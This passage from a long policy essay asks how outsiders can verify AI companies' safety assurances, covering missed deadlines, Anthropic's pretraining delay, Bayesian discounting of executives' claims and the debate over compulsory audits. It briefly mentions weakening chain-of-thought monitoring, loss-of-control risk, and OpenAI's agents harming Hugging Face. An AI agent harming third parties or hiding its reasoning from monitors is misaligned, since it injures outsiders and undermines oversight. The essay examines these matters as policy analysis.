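Pachocki also said that he planned to write more on the subject, and four days later, on 6 September, he published *An Alien Mind*. In it he admitted that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He had also said that OpenAI would share more about Astra's design, but the essay does not describe it.

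The EU's AI Office could learn more, because OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires it to send the office a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale. According to TNW, the report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. These samples would help the office judge the tests, but they cannot contain reasoning that the model never wrote down.

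### Late documents and a revised framework

Even a promise to publish a document by a certain date, which should be the easiest kind to check, can be disputed if a company and its critics disagree about which event sets the deadline. In 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental and that it published these cards when a model became generally available, which happened in June, so by that measure the card was early. Critics, who later included 60 British parliamentarians, pointed out that the public had been using the model without the card.

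Google's argument is weak because people who use an experimental model face the same dangers as people who use a finished one. Its wording also let Google decide when the duty began. But the delay was short, and Google said it had tested the model for safety before release.

xAI's case is plainer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It published a draft on time but said that a revised version would follow within three months. The date passed on 10 May, and TechCrunch reported that xAI had not acknowledged missing it. The finished framework appeared on 20 August, more than three months late. The company's Grok 4 model had gone on sale in July, and its model card also came out in August. Nobody needed inside access to find any of this out, only a calendar.

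Anthropic met its published safety framework partly by changing it. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of the framework's stricter security levels so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released the first model to which it applied that level. In February 2026, it dropped the general commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind one company while its competitors pressed ahead.

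Anthropic announced these changes and had always reserved the right to make them, so it did not break its earlier promises as xAI did when it missed a deadline. Kaplan's reason is also serious, since a pause by one careful company might hand the lead to a careless one. But competitors were already pressing ahead in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment to pause. A company that can rewrite a promise when it becomes inconvenient has committed only to announcing the change, so anyone who relied on the pause lost its protection just as if Anthropic had broken its promise.

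The 2026 version did include a promise that the public could check. Anthropic said it would publish regular reports on the risks from its models, and it has done so. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to the August 2026 report. The public can confirm that this report exists, but not that it is complete.

### Did Anthropic delay its next model?

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data.

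Amodei said that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also said that no particular incident had prompted it, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to work such as alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

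In the announcement, Anthropic reported that it had not begun pretraining by 30 November, but it could only promise to wait until January. The length of the delay depends on when Anthropic had planned to start, which Amodei did not say. If the planned date was 30 November and pretraining started on 1 January, the delay would be less than five weeks.

What Anthropic would otherwise have done is even harder to confirm. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether the company might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. An outsider would see the same thing in either case. Another commenter replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead.

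That reply is persuasive about the dates, because many employees must know whether a large training run has begun. Far fewer will know why it was delayed. Late chips or unfinished data can also delay a run, and an executive with several reasons for a delay might sincerely give the one that sounds best.

To confirm the whole claim, an outsider would need to see:

- a plan from before the decision, with a start date and the chips set aside for the run;
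- messages or minutes from the time of the decision that give the reasons for it;
- logs of what the company's chips were doing from November to January;
- the standard of security and alignment that Anthropic had set itself, and its assessments against that standard before and after the delay.

Watching the data centres from outside would not help much, because Anthropic's research continued during the delay and its chips probably stayed busy. A checker would also have to know what Anthropic counts as its "next model" and whether smaller runs are exempt. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company pausing alone has the advantage of defining the pause to suit its own organisation. This makes a pause easier to carry out, but a checker then has to start from the company's definition.

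Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company with access much like an employee's. He wants the law to require them at every frontier developer, partly to verify that safety practices "operate as described" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If Anthropic's evaluators can see its training schedules, they could easily confirm the dates, but the motive would be harder to confirm. Everyone else will have to wait for the model's release. A February release would cast serious doubt on a January start, but a summer release would fit a genuine delay and an ordinary gap equally well.

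People sometimes take a sacrifice as proof of sincerity. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland, whose organisation forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Investors did not seem to mind the delay either. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, although Amodei's essay also contained other news.

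Amodei has described a similar delay before, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. An outsider would need much the same records to confirm his account.

In the same essay, Amodei made a promise that is easier to check. He said that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this period absurdly short. But its length and starting point are defined, and an evaluator with the model's usage logs could look for breaches, though staff might dispute which research was "aimed at" improving capabilities.

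Amodei is probably telling the truth that the start of pretraining was delayed, since staff could easily expose a lie. For now, the only evidence that safety was the main reason is his word.

### What a scorecard can add

These cases cannot show which company is the most reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic appear often partly because they say a lot about safety and journalists watch them closely, and a company that makes no promises cannot break any. A fair comparison would have to cover every commitment of a certain kind and judge all the companies by the same rules.

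*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about carrying out the eight commitments that companies had made from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, although its leader has faced the most public doubt.

As with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, however, a low score may only mean that a company disclosed little. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study left out xAI, which had not signed.

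## Whether a record of poor candour is a reason to doubt safety assurances

When outsiders cannot see a company's records, they have to decide how far to believe whoever speaks for it. Many of Altman's critics think his word deserves less weight because of what his former directors said about him in 2023. Their reasoning, which could apply to any leader, has six steps:

1. People who were well placed to know judged that the leader was not consistently candid.
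2. Their judgment was sound.
3. A leader's lack of candour towards a board is evidence about the same leader's candour towards the public.
4. The safety assurance rests on the leader's word.
5. Believing the assurance would be costly if it were false.
6. Listeners should therefore give the assurance less weight until someone else confirms it.

OpenAI's board announced that it had made such a judgment about Altman. Some colleagues have had a different experience. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified at the 2026 trial that in all his direct dealings with Altman "he's been honest with me", according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. Achiam and the directors could both be right, because a person who is not *consistently* candid may still have many honest conversations.

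### How much less weight

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a speaker's reliability matters. Suppose a listener thinks a safety practice is 50% likely to exist, and the chief executive then says that it does. Chief executives like to mention real safety practices, so assume this one would mention a real practice 98% of the time. How much the listener should revise the 50% estimate then depends on how often the same person would claim a practice that did not exist.

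Suppose that 50 of 100 possible practices are real. If a fairly reliable speaker claims 49 of the real practices and 5 of the 50 unreal ones, a listener should be 49/54, or about 91%, confident that a given claim is true. If a less reliable speaker claims 49 of the real practices and 25 of the unreal ones, hearing a claim should raise the listener's confidence from 50% to only 49/74, or about 66%.

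Let *p* be the listener's starting probability that a claim is true, *t* the chance that the speaker makes the claim if it is true, and *f* the chance that the speaker makes it if it is false. After hearing the claim, the listener's new probability is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table keeps *t* at 98% and varies *p* and *f*. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often any AI executive claims a practice that does not exist.

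| How often the speaker claims an unreal practice | Listener started at 20% | Listener started at 50% | Listener started at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 91% | 99% |
| 30% | 45% | 77% | 97% |
| 50% | 33% | 66% | 95% |
| 98% | 20% | 50% | 90% |

Even the speaker who claims half of the practices that do not exist raises the listener's confidence in a claim from 50% to 66%. A leader's poor record makes their claim weaker evidence that a practice exists, but it does not show that the practice is missing. The claim would be evidence against the practice only if the leader made it more often when it was false than when it was true, which would be unlikely even from a dishonest leader. If the leader would make the claim equally often in either case, it should not change the listener's confidence. The speaker's reliability also matters less to someone who already has good reasons to believe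 the claim.

The calculation works the same way whether the speaker lied, was too optimistic or was badly briefed, because a false claim misleads the listener in each case. It can also cover true but misleading statements, such as a report that a model passed its review when staff had reviewed only an earlier version. Such statements count as false claims here because customers take them to mean something false.

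### Is this just an attack on the person?

Arguments about a speaker's character are often bad ones. Rejecting a claim because of who makes it, without looking at the evidence, is the *ad hominem* fallacy. If OpenAI published a test that any competent laboratory could repeat, Altman's character would not affect whether the result was right.

It is different when outsiders' only evidence for an assurance is that somebody gave it. Philosophers call such evidence testimony, and they have long disagreed about why anyone is entitled to rely on it. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that people are right to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. David Hume thought that trust in witnesses had to rest on experience of their reliability, and he counted a doubtful character and a personal interest in the matter as grounds for suspicion. A record of poor candour matters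 on both views. For Reid it would be a reason to withdraw the usual trust, and for Hume it would be part of the experience on which trust depends.

American federal courts make a similar distinction. Judges generally exclude evidence of bad character offered to show that someone probably misbehaved on a particular occasion. But they let lawyers attack a witness's character for truthfulness, because jurors have to decide whether to believe the witness.

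Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, relied heavily on this at the trial. According to The Standard, he told jurors in his closing argument that Altman's credibility was "directly at issue" and that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". The second claim went too far, since defendants can win on evidence that doesn't depend on their leader's word, and OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late. Similarly, a company whose chief executive nobody trusts can still show that a model is safe if it lets other people examine the evidence.

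### Whether the accusers were right

Altman's defenders can also question his accusers' reliability, and the accusers' lost board seats, their rival companies and Musk's lawsuit are good reasons for caution. But anyone who makes this argument accepts that a speaker's interests and history matter, so they cannot object on principle when critics bring up Altman's.

The order of events somewhat supports the accusers. The directors announced their judgment before any of them had lost a seat and before Murati or Sutskever had a rival company, so those grievances cannot explain it. Toner is a partial exception, because she says Altman had already tried to push her off the board. Marcus gives another reason to think the directors were sincere. They agreed to give up control and bring Altman back when the alternative was the company's collapse, and people who wanted revenge would probably have let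 it collapse.

Sincere people can still be wrong, and these accusers did not all reach their view independently. Sutskever's memo to the independent directors drew heavily on evidence from Murati, so treating Murati, Sutskever and the board as separate witnesses counts some of that evidence more than once.

The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI #12* that the directors were right to dismiss Altman, relying mainly on reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. One incident in that reporting closely resembles a public safety assurance. Altman reportedly claimed that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Altman rejects the picture of him as dishonest, and he may have been mistaken about the approvals. The allegation is specific enough that the safety board's records could show whether his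 statement was accurate.

According to thezvi, either the directors had a duty to dismiss Altman or they are lying about what happened. A third possibility is that they described events honestly but misjudged some of them, for example by taking a misunderstanding for a lie.

However, Taylor and Summers later found Altman "highly forthcoming", and their evidence is more recent than the former directors'. But he knew they were examining his conduct, so their evidence is a better guide to how he behaves when someone is checking than when no one is. Even his supporters could accept this as a reason for checking.

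Listeners can use the argument without settling this dispute. Suppose a leader could be either speaker in the example, the one who claims 10% of the practices that aren't real or the one who claims 50%. A listener who thinks these equally likely should use the average, 30%, and would be about 77% confident after hearing the claim. A listener who thinks the accusers have only a one in four chance of being right should use 20% and would be about 83% confident. A disputed record therefore justifies some discount, but a smaller one than a proven record would.

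### Whether dishonesty carries over from one setting to another

OpenAI's former directors complained about what Altman told them in private. Lying in public is riskier, because hundreds of employees may read the statement and know that it is false. So a leader who is not fully truthful in private meetings might still be careful to tell the truth in public.

This is a good objection for claims that many employees can judge, such as whether Anthropic has delayed a training run. But very few people may know that a manager removed a tester's objection from a summary, and those who do may have strong reasons to stay silent. The discount should be larger for claims that so few people can judge.

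Psychologists have long disagreed about how consistent people's honesty is across settings. Some think behaviour depends mostly on the situation, so somebody who cheats in one setting may be honest in another. Others think traits such as honesty influence conduct almost everywhere. Financial economists have tested this on executives, whose misreporting sometimes leaves public records.

Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), in *Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, used background checks to find chief executives and finance chiefs with legal infractions, from traffic violations to drug charges and domestic violence. Executives with such records were more likely to be named for fraudulent reporting by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The chief executive's record did not predict fraud by other insiders or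 unintentional errors in the accounts, which suggests that the risk lay with the individual rather than with a generally lax company.

The checks were expensive, so the samples were small, and the researchers deliberately included a far higher proportion of fraudulent firms than the economy has. They could also count only fraud that the SEC had detected and pursued. If investigators look harder at executives with a record, the link will appear stronger than it is. Davidson and colleagues tried several corrections for this and for the possibility that certain executives end up at certain firms, and their results held up.

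Traffic offences are very different from false statements about a company. Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2015), in *Suspect CEOs, Unethical Culture, and Corporate Misbehavior*, used a measure much closer to dishonesty at work, the backdating of stock options. A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. Some executives secretly had the paperwork dated to an earlier day when the price was lower, which made the option more valuable at the shareholders' expense. Using data from 1992 to 2009, the researchers identified 249 chief executives who appeared to have systematically profited from backdating.

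They compared these executives' firms with others of similar size in the same industries. Fraud occurred at 8.82% of the suspect executives' firms and 2.94% of the others. The suspect firms were also 14.55% more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts, which can be a sign of adjusted accounts.

Earnings management, or adjusting accounts to reach a target, increased after suspect executives arrived at new firms. This makes it less likely that dishonest firms had simply attracted dishonest leaders. But the effects were concentrated among executives hired from outside. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg helped to found their companies, and Pichai was promoted from within Google, so the clearest evidence is about a different kind of leader.

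The label "suspect" was also a statistical inference. Chance alone would have produced about 50 of the 249 suspects, so perhaps that many had done nothing wrong. Even after a threefold increase, the risk of fraud was small. More than 91% of the suspects' firms had no fraud that the study counted, although some fraud no doubt went undetected.

*Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) used customer records that hackers had published from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking extramarital affairs. The researchers matched the site's paying users to lists of professionals. They found 95 paying users among 2,654 chief executives and 2,797 finance chiefs of public companies between 2008 and 2014.

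In a given year, about 5.6% of firms in the sample faced a shareholder class action or had to correct their accounts. The probability was 5.6 percentage points higher, or roughly double, when the chief executive or finance chief was a paying user, after adjusting for differences such as the firm's size and the executives' ages. However, a lawsuit can be baseless and a correction can follow an honest mistake. Use of the site by other senior executives made no difference, so the result does not seem to come from a general culture of cheating. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully rule out other explanations, such as firms prone to misconduct choosing unethical leaders.

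Their work on financial advisers is more useful for judging an executive's word. Advisers who paid for the site had about twice the odds of professional misconduct, but earlier research they cite found that advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely to offend again. People's conduct at work is therefore a better guide than their private lives, and deciding whether to believe a system card doesn't require investigating an executive's marriage.

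No study has tested whether leaders who withhold information from a board also give the public false safety assurances. The inference is easier in Altman's case than in these studies because the allegations concern his conduct in the same job and some are about safety. But it is also harder because he disputes much of what his former colleagues say, whereas the researchers started from court files, payment records and share prices.

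The results still give a rough idea of how much it might be reasonable to discount a speaker's assurances. If a bad record doubled a speaker's rate of false claims from 10% to 20%, a listener who started out 50% confident in a claim would end up 83% confident after hearing it, instead of 91%. If the rate tripled, the listener would end up 77% confident. A fivefold increase, like the one among financial advisers, would bring the figure down to 66%. Fraud and false safety claims are different, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that listeners should moderately discount assurances from someone with a record of poor candour rather than disbelieve them outright.

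### Whose word is it?

*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says world is 'right to be afraid'* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 Altman told a conference in San Francisco, "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing". His reasons were that it was the right thing and that OpenAI felt the magnitude of the matter. This assurance rests entirely on his word. It would be weak evidence from anyone, because almost any chief executive would say the same about their own company, including a sincere one whose company later behaved badly. Altman's record hardly matters here, because the statement gave so little evidence to discount.

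A system card, by contrast, may have dozens of contributors, and a reader who distrusts the chief executive has no obvious reason to distrust the engineer who ran a test. If the card reports detailed results, several people would have to take part in a lie or ignore it. Altman's record is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the whole document, because it is the company's statement rather than one person's.

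Having several authors protects readers less well against omissions, because one senior person can cut a paragraph after everyone else has finished. Authors can also repeat a leader's mistake in good faith. If Murati had passed on what she says Altman told her, that lawyers had cleared a model to skip its safety review, an honest colleague might have written that the model needed no review, which would have been false.

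A leader may also affect other people's work indirectly. Besides legal records, Davidson and colleagues examined whether chief executives owned expensive cars, boats or houses. Those who did were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but other insiders at their firms committed fraud more often and the accounts contained more errors. Both differences grew the longer the executive stayed. The researchers attribute this to these executives running looser organisations. Luxury goods are an odd measure of management style, but the result is a reason not to assume that staff will make up for a careless leader.

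Leaders can also be unaware of what their own companies do. In May 2024 Altman apologised for exit agreements under which departing OpenAI employees risked losing their equity if they criticised the company. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he wrote, according to Fortune (2024), adding that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. If that is right, he could have honestly assured people that OpenAI let its former staff speak freely, and the assurance would have been false.

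### What a mistake would cost, and when the discount should end

Altman himself acknowledged the high stakes at the same conference, saying "I think the world is right to be afraid of this," according to The News International. But checking takes time and money, and a listener who distrusts everything will sometimes reject a good product or delay a useful one.

Suppose that relying on a safeguard that did not exist would cost a hospital £10 million, and that a reliable check would cost £2 million. If the hospital hears about the safeguard from the more reliable speaker in the example, it has a 9% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of about £0.9 million, so checking is not worth the money. With the less reliable speaker, the chance is 34% and the expected loss is £3.4 million, so the hospital should check. If the possible loss were £100 million, it should check whichever of them was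 speaking, and the speaker's record would not affect the decision.

Confirmation can restore most of the confidence lost because of a speaker's poor record. Suppose the less reliable speaker has left a listener 66% confident. If an auditor with the more reliable speaker's error rates then examines the records and confirms the practice, the listener's confidence should rise to about 95%. This works only if the auditor's mistakes are independent of the speaker's, so an auditor who just writes down the chief executive's answer adds nothing.

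Repeated checks would also show how reliable a leader is. A listener might at first think a leader equally likely to be the 10% speaker or the 50% speaker. If an outsider then checks five of the leader's claims, each of which had an even chance of being true beforehand, and all five hold up, the listener should become about 83% confident that the leader is the more reliable of the two. A single false claim would lower that confidence, and it would take roughly four confirmed claims to make up for it. Somebody other than the company would have to choose which claims to check, since even an unreliable leader could pick five that were true.

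## Whether every company should be checked, whoever leads it

How much to trust Altman's word depends on disputed evidence about him. Many supporters of outside checks think they don't need to settle that dispute, because every frontier developer, whoever runs it, benefits when people believe its models are safe.

On the Senate floor on 29 September 2026, Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, asked whether people should trust, "not any individual CEO or board of directors", but companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation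 above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a safety scare that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost its owners $14 billion.

Companies sometimes resist such pressure. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions".

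Honest chief executives feel the pressure too. Test results are often ambiguous, and someone who picks the more convenient of two defensible readings twenty times will end up with an overly favourable picture without lying. Bad news may also never reach them. If a tester's warning has to pass through four successive summaries, and each author has a 10% chance of leaving it out as a minor detail, the chief executive has only about a 66% chance of seeing it.

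Leaders can also leave before their companies' promises fall due. In November 2023, OpenAI replaced Sam Altman with Mira Murati as chief executive overnight, four months after promising computing power to safety research over the next four years. Anyone who had believed that promise because of Altman's character would have had to decide again whether to believe it under Murati.

Anthropic is a good test of whether a company's declared concern for safety protects it from these incentives. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bipartisan bill already before the House, and thought it read as though business interests had won. The second claim is a critic's guess about motive, and a company might also propose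 a weak bill because it doubts a strong one can pass. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models.

### When words carry little information

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what happens when a speaker knows something a listener doesn't, faces no direct penalty for lying, and wants something slightly different from what the listener wants. Suppose a company knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100. Customers want to trust the model as much as it deserves, but the company wants them to trust it 10 points more. If customers believed exact scores, a company with a score of 60 would report 70. Customers would learn to subtract 10, the company would start reporting 80, and the adjustments would soon make the scores meaningless.

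Vaguer statements can still be credible. If all scores are equally likely beforehand, and both sides mind large errors disproportionately more than small ones, this company can credibly tell customers whether its score is above or below 30, but nothing more precise. Customers who hear "below 30" will assume 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above 30" will assume 65. A company whose score is exactly 30 would like them to assume 40, which is 25 points from either figure, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. It does better by saying "above" if its score is higher and "below" if its score is lower, so it tells the truth in both cases. If the company wanted only 5 extra points of trust, it could credibly distinguish three ranges. If it wanted 25 or more, customers could learn nothing from its statements.

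AI safety claims do not fit this model exactly. A false claim can lead to a lawsuit or an embarrassing leak, and a disaster would hurt the company too, so its interests partly match the public's. Some leaders would also refuse to exaggerate, whatever they stood to gain. But listeners who cannot tell those leaders from the rest have to discount what all of them say, which gives an honest company its own reason to want a checker. The model best fits vague claims that few people could show to be false, such as a company's statement that its reviewers looked at all the risks that matter.

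### When silence gives a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, examined the opposite case, in which a seller can easily prove what it says. Suppose five companies have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each can publish verifiable proof of its score. If none of them publishes, customers will assume each company has the average score, 60. The company with 100 therefore publishes. The average of the other four is 50, so the company with 80 publishes too, and then the companies with 60 and 40 do the same. Only the worst company has no reason to publish, and customers can work out its score from its silence.

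This requires no law, so it is a good argument for leaving disclosure to the market, but even modest harm from publishing is enough to stop it. If publishing harmed a company as much as losing 25 points of trust, for instance by revealing trade secrets, the companies with 100 and 80 would still publish. The company with 60 would not, because it would gain only 20 points. Customers would then assume 40 for each of the three silent companies, and the one with 20 would look twice as safe as it was.

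| What has to be true for silence to look suspicious | Whether it is true of AI safety |
|---|---|
| A company can cheaply prove a good result | Yes for a published document; for internal work, only if an outsider can see the records |
| It cannot fake one | Mostly, if the checker chooses the evidence; less so if the company chooses its own tests |
| Listeners know that the company has a result | Often not, since outsiders may never hear that a test took place |
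| Silence has no innocent explanation | No, because some details would help attackers or competitors |
| Listeners punish silence | Not much: OpenAI was in a group that averaged 36 out of 100 for transparency, and investors still value it at over a trillion dollars |

Voluntary checks can make a company's silence harder to notice. METR's exercise in early 2026 let any of the four companies withdraw without the public knowing. This probably made them more willing to take part, but it meant that nobody could draw a conclusion from a company's absence. A compulsory check would solve this, because everyone would know that a result existed and that somebody outside the company had seen it.

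### What supporters want

Christiano's standard of "externally verifiable behavior and results" is easiest to understand given how serious he thinks the danger is. When he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, he put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, while stressing that these figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wanted developers to share evidence about the risks and how well their safeguards worked, and thought domestic and international coordination would also be needed. He did not set out a scheme of compulsory audits in his statement. Although he was a new director with a seat on OpenAI's safety committee, he told the public not to treat his presence there as a reason for confidence.

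Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 is more detailed. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he would like the law to require:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or put one to use internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Sensitive details would go to evaluators or regulators.
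- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, through a defined procedure.
- Every frontier developer would have to take in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days.
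- The law would moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His argument, which did not concern anyone's honesty, was that even if Anthropic and most of its competitors were perfectly safe, a single company that defected could endanger the public.

Amodei also believes that voluntary effort achieves a good deal. He describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" resembles Grossman and Milgrom's result, since a good company gains by showing what it does and others have to follow. It has the same limit, because recruits can reward only the practices they know about.

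OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, says that democratic governments, rather than companies alone, must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards and accountability mechanisms. The same month, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

### The case against compulsion

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would create rules large companies could afford to follow but start-ups couldn't. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that fixed costs are a heavier burden on small companies. A safety check costing $2 million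 would take 0.02% of a company's revenue if it had sales of $10 billion, and 20% if it had sales of $10 million.

But Amodei's principles are about frontier models, not small custom ones. Anthropic's June proposal also tied civil penalties to a company's global annual revenue, as Quartz (2026) reported, so a small company would at least face smaller fines. VandeHei and Allen instead reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that anybody can download and alter. But Sacks's objection gets stronger as a law covers more small models.

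Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft bill would prevent stronger regulation later, whereas Sacks fears rules that are too heavy. Both have reason to be suspicious when companies help write the law that will govern them, which is a good reason for Congress to take drafts from others too. But a company's support for a rule does not make the rule bad.

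Opponents also worry about security, because every evaluator with access to a company's systems is one more person who could leak its methods or have a password stolen by a foreign spy. Amodei would limit this risk by keeping the most sensitive material out of public reports, and companies already trust their own employees with that material. Some extra risk would remain, so evaluators should see only what they need to answer their question.

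A related objection is that checks would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, describes AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. Amodei accepts that regulation must take account of this, and would combine regulation with tighter controls on chip exports, limits on Chinese access to data centres, and better protection against theft. Checking alone might cause little delay. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and an outsider could have examined it during most of that time. The delay would be longer if companies had to restart the checks whenever they retrained a model.

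Official approval might also give people false confidence. Suppose overworked inspectors pass 98% of the models that are safe and 80% of those that aren't. A customer who was 50% confident that a model was safe should be only 55% confident after it passes, but will probably feel much surer than that. If a law also gave inspectors a deadline and they didn't finish in time, the company could release its model and truthfully say it had followed the official process. The risk of false confidence is a serious objection to poor checks, including voluntary ones. Inspectors could reduce it by publishing what they examined and what they didn't have time to examine.

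The White House prefers companies to police themselves. When reporters asked Trump why people should trust technology leaders to do so, he replied, "Because they’re outstanding people", according to Roll Call. That argument depends on the leaders' character, so it fails if he has misjudged any of them or if one retires. Basu reports that after the White House accord, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, whereas Amodei, who also signed it, called it only "a start".

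The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a better case for restraint. Its policy analyst Juan Londoño argued in the Washington Examiner that rigid rules could hold back a fast-moving technology before anyone fully understood its benefits. He added that an administration that responds to every advance with heavier regulation hardly has a policy. Companies can revise a voluntary standard in weeks, while a bad law may last for decades. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño called the companies' commitment "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions unanswered.

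Yet Londoño does not think every voluntary arrangement is good enough. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (August 2026), he criticised the White House for keeping its framework for testing AI models secret. The headline of the Cato Institute's summary was that a voluntary, unpublished framework "Won't Reassure Anyone". So although he firmly opposes heavy regulation, he agrees that people need to see how the checking works.

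### Where the two sides part

Few people on either side object to outside checks in principle. They disagree about whether companies will submit to good ones without a law, which depends largely on who bears the consequences when an assurance turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a safeguard has a 1% chance of being missing, its absence would cause $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million check would reveal the problem in time. The expected harm is $10 million, so the check is well worth its cost. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss is $1 million, and an honest and competent chief executive could decide that the check was a waste of money. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would order the check even if no law required one.

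Voluntary checks are therefore most promising where the people at risk are customers who can leave or claim compensation, and weaker where strangers are at risk. Hugging Face, for example, became a victim of OpenAI's agents without having to rely on any assurance from OpenAI. No company could pay for the damage from the worst dangers, such as an engineered epidemic, so a company's own losses would never give it enough reason to check.

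This argument supports compulsory checks for severe risks to outsiders much more clearly than it supports checks on everything an AI company does. It also assumes that the checks work. If they failed to detect most missing safeguards, Sacks's objection about cost would be much harder to answer.

### The bill that the Senate blocked

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, tried to pass a bill requiring reviews of frontier models. According to Roll Call, it would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent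 threat to national security.

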